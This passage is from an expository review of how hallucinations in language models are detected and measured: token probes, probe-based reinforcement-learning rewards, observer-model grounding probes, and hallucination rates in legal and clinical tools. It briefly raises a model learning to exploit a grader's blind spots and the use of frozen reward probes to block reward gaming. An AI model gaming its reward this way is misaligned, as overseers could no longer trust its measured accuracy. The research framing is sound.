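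The basic probe is linear and scores every token. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A second version also trains LoRA weights inside the model, which improves detection but can change the model's answers unless training penalises such changes. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
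|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The training data included answers to LongFact and TriviaQA questions but none from HealthBench or MATH. On HealthBench, the subject changed but the definition of an invented entity stayed the same, and the AUROC did not fall, as expected if consistent labels help detectors transfer. But the probes were also trained on about 25,000 answers from five models, a more varied collection than most earlier probes had, so the labels may not be the only reason for the result.

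The probes still worked on MATH, even though the definition had changed. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, and the solutions contained no names or citations to check. The probes had less of an advantage with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and on MATH the linear probe scored slightly below semantic entropy (0.845 versus 0.852).

The probes also worked on text from other models. When one model processed another's answers, its LoRA probe usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe for the model that wrote them. Probes trained only on long answers were less than 0.05 behind on short ones, but those trained only on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long ones. Developers therefore can't rely on cheap trivia questions to avoid the expense of labelling long answers.

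The best probes catch about 70% of the invented entities in long answers at a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. In an answer with 54 sound entities and six invented ones, a user would see about nine warnings, five of them false, and two invented entities would go unflagged. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to interrupt doubtful answers and replace them with "I don't know". Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

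Entity probes can also miss false claims about real entities. The claim that Virginia Woolf wrote *Middlemarch*, for example, names a real author and a real book, so it contains no invented entity. Claude sometimes labelled a longer phrase to capture such errors, which made the definition of an entity less precise.

### Training a model with a probe's scores

A cheap detector can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Gemma 3 12B, using an extended version of the LongFact questions and labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Their system has three stages:

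1. One probe finds each checkable claim in an answer, and another estimates the chance that the claim is false.
2. If that chance is high, a separate prompt asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. Training rewards high scores, provided the text is also readable and relevant.

The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained cannot raise its reward just by changing its own internal states.

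The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it generated 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and kept the best. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Another 13 came from fixing or retracting the flagged claims. The remaining 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors without help from the probes, so a developer who deployed that model alone would lose most of the benefit.

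The original model also improved by roughly 31% without reinforcement learning when the researchers added the probes and inserted its corrections. The main reason to use probes in training is that they are cheaper. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini grade the same responses.

Outside the training domain, Prasad and colleagues checked mainly for side effects. Across ten general benchmarks, the trained model's score fell by 2 points on the knowledge test MMLU and changed by no more than 1 point on the others. The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become vaguer. Inserting corrections reduced the number to 59.1. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time.

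These checks suggest that training did little damage, but none of them measured hallucination in summaries, conversations or other tasks. The final evaluation used the same kind of questions and the same Gemini grading process as the training data. If Gemini regularly mistakes some type of false claim for a true one, the system could learn to make such claims and still score well. The researchers audited labels by hand, which reduces this risk.

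### Checking an answer against a document

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from supplied documents, eases the memory limit that Guo and Li describe. It also lets a detector check whether the document supports a statement, rather than whether the statement is true. The detector can do this using the text it has been given, but it will miss a false statement if the document contains the same mistake.

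Most probes use the internal states of the model that wrote the answer, so outsiders cannot apply them to a closed model such as GPT-4. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid this by giving the document, question and finished answer to a second model, the "observer", which generates no text. The method averages the observer's middle-layer states over the tokens of the answer, reduces the result to 512 numbers, and feeds these to a logistic regression trained on 15,090 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth.

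With Qwen2.5 14B as the observer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.894 on 2,700 test answers. Since pooling different tasks can inflate this figure, Rathmayr and colleagues also scored each task separately. The probe reached 0.880 on data-to-text writing, 0.858 on questions and 0.838 on summaries, an average of 0.859. Pooling therefore added only 0.035, and the probe can evidently tell supported from unsupported answers within a task. In the Samsung study's version of this check, ReDeEP's AUROC fell by about 0.20.

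Reading the observer's internal states also worked much better than asking it whether the document supported the answer. Asking directly gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728 across four observers, but the researchers tried only one prompt and did not tune it.

Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on question-answering data that labelled answers as correct or incorrect and included no documents. These probes scored 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, despite having at least six times as many training examples. Part of the gap came from technical differences between the probes, and a closer comparison reduces it to between 0.08 and 0.21. The result fits the view that training labels should match what a detector is meant to detect, but the missing documents could also explain it.

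Even with a fixed question, the probes did not always transfer well to new data. The researchers tested their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval, another collection of sound and hallucinated answers. AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The weaker result on dialogue may be because RAGTruth contains none, but AUROCs still fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on summaries, which RAGTruth does contain.

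A second model may also help to locate the token where a hallucination begins. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found that a second model, even a smaller one, can match or beat detection based on the internal states of the model that generated the text. The task remains difficult. Using the generating model's own states, the best F1 score was 0.35 out of 1, where F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right.

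### Legal research

Legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinate, although law seems well suited to retrieval because databases hold the text of past decisions. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant legal research companies in the United States, promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested its Lexis+ AI and two tools from its rival Thomson Reuters in spring 2024. The three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of about 200 legal questions.

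The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. LexisNexis promises only that its citations link to real documents. For example, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It linked to a real case decided by another judge, which is consistent with the company's promise but counts as a hallucination under the researchers' definition.

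Magesh and colleagues' definition was workable in practice. When a fourth rater independently assessed 48 of the answers, there was 85% agreement with the original verdicts.

A tool's hallucination rate also depends on how often it gives a usable answer. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six. But Ask Practical Law AI refused or gave no supporting citation on 62% of the questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. Among the remaining answers, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

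These figures are now old, and beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study appears to describe earlier versions of the products. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a Westlaw tool that the study did not cover.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used a narrower definition, counting a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. They asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The rate fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates are not comparable with the Stanford figures, which are percentages of answers rather than citations.

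The narrow definition also leaves out the common problem of citing a real authority for a proposition it does not support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that this happened in 933 (42%) of the 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations listed in a public tracker.

Demir tested a related weakness by giving models a passage from a court opinion and asking which of several holdings (legal rulings) it was citing. In 1,670 cases he removed the correct holding, so the right response was "none of these". Six general-purpose models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these cases. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also rejected all the options in 26% of the cases where one was correct, while each of the other models did so in less than 8%.

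Automatic checking works better for some citation errors than for others. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built a test set with five types of error and asked GPT-5 to find them using search tools. GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because page information was hard to obtain. Its overall recall was 84.4% and its F1 score was 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

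### Clinical work

Medical evaluations can use an even more specific reference. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) tested a system that checks prescriptions for problems. The hallucinations it counted were wrong dosing advice, false statements about what a drug treats, and drug interactions not listed in the package insert. The system hallucinated on 42 of 213 prescriptions (19.7%) without access to the inserts, and on ten (4.7%) when given the relevant information from them.

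This is strong evidence that retrieval helps when a task has a clear reference, because both versions reviewed the same prescriptions and raters agreed well on the errors. Eight of the ten remaining hallucinations concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs. The model may have drawn unsupported conclusions when several inserts overlapped.

Other clinical studies show how much the rate depends on what researchers count. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (2026), an average of 2.35% of each note's content was hallucinated, but 8.56% of the notes contained at least one hallucination. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) found that 55.0% of 300 references on neurocritical care contained some inaccuracy and 28.3% were to publications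 that do not exist.

A hallucination rate also doesn't show how serious the errors are. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. Of these, 1.47% were hallucinated, and 44% of those could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, object that ordinary rates give a made-up citation the same weight as a made-up treatment protocol.

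In 45 of their 100 questions on orthodontics, Allaf and Ozcan named something that does not exist, so any detailed answer had to be unsupported. This makes the answers easy to label, but such questions test only one kind of error.

### What each new domain requires

A developer who moves to a new domain has to choose a reference, label answers against it and retest the detector. The reference may also need updating. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* (2026), for example, judged advice on heart failure mainly against a 2022 clinical guideline. When doctors revise such a guideline, some of the old labels become wrong.

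A hospital or law firm whose system makes few errors would also need its own labelled answers to choose a better cut-off than the default. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an F1 score of 0.763 on all the RAGTruth answers at its default cut-off, but only about 0.40 on the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, of which about 10% were hallucinated.

Even within medicine, a low hallucination rate on one task is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in clinical notes, but *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* found them in 74.4% of the models' readings of medical images. The studies used different units and models, but the tasks also differ, because a note-writing system can follow a record of the consultation, while an image-reading system has to work out the findings itself. Giving the image-reading models the patient's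 clinical background reduced the rate from 83.5% to 67.4%.

Researchers therefore struggle to produce one figure for a whole profession. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), a review of 21 sources, did not combine their results because the studies differed in their designs, models, measures and definitions of hallucination. Some uses also have few measurements to combine. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) found that only two of the 11 studies it reviewed had measured how often the models hallucinated or made errors.
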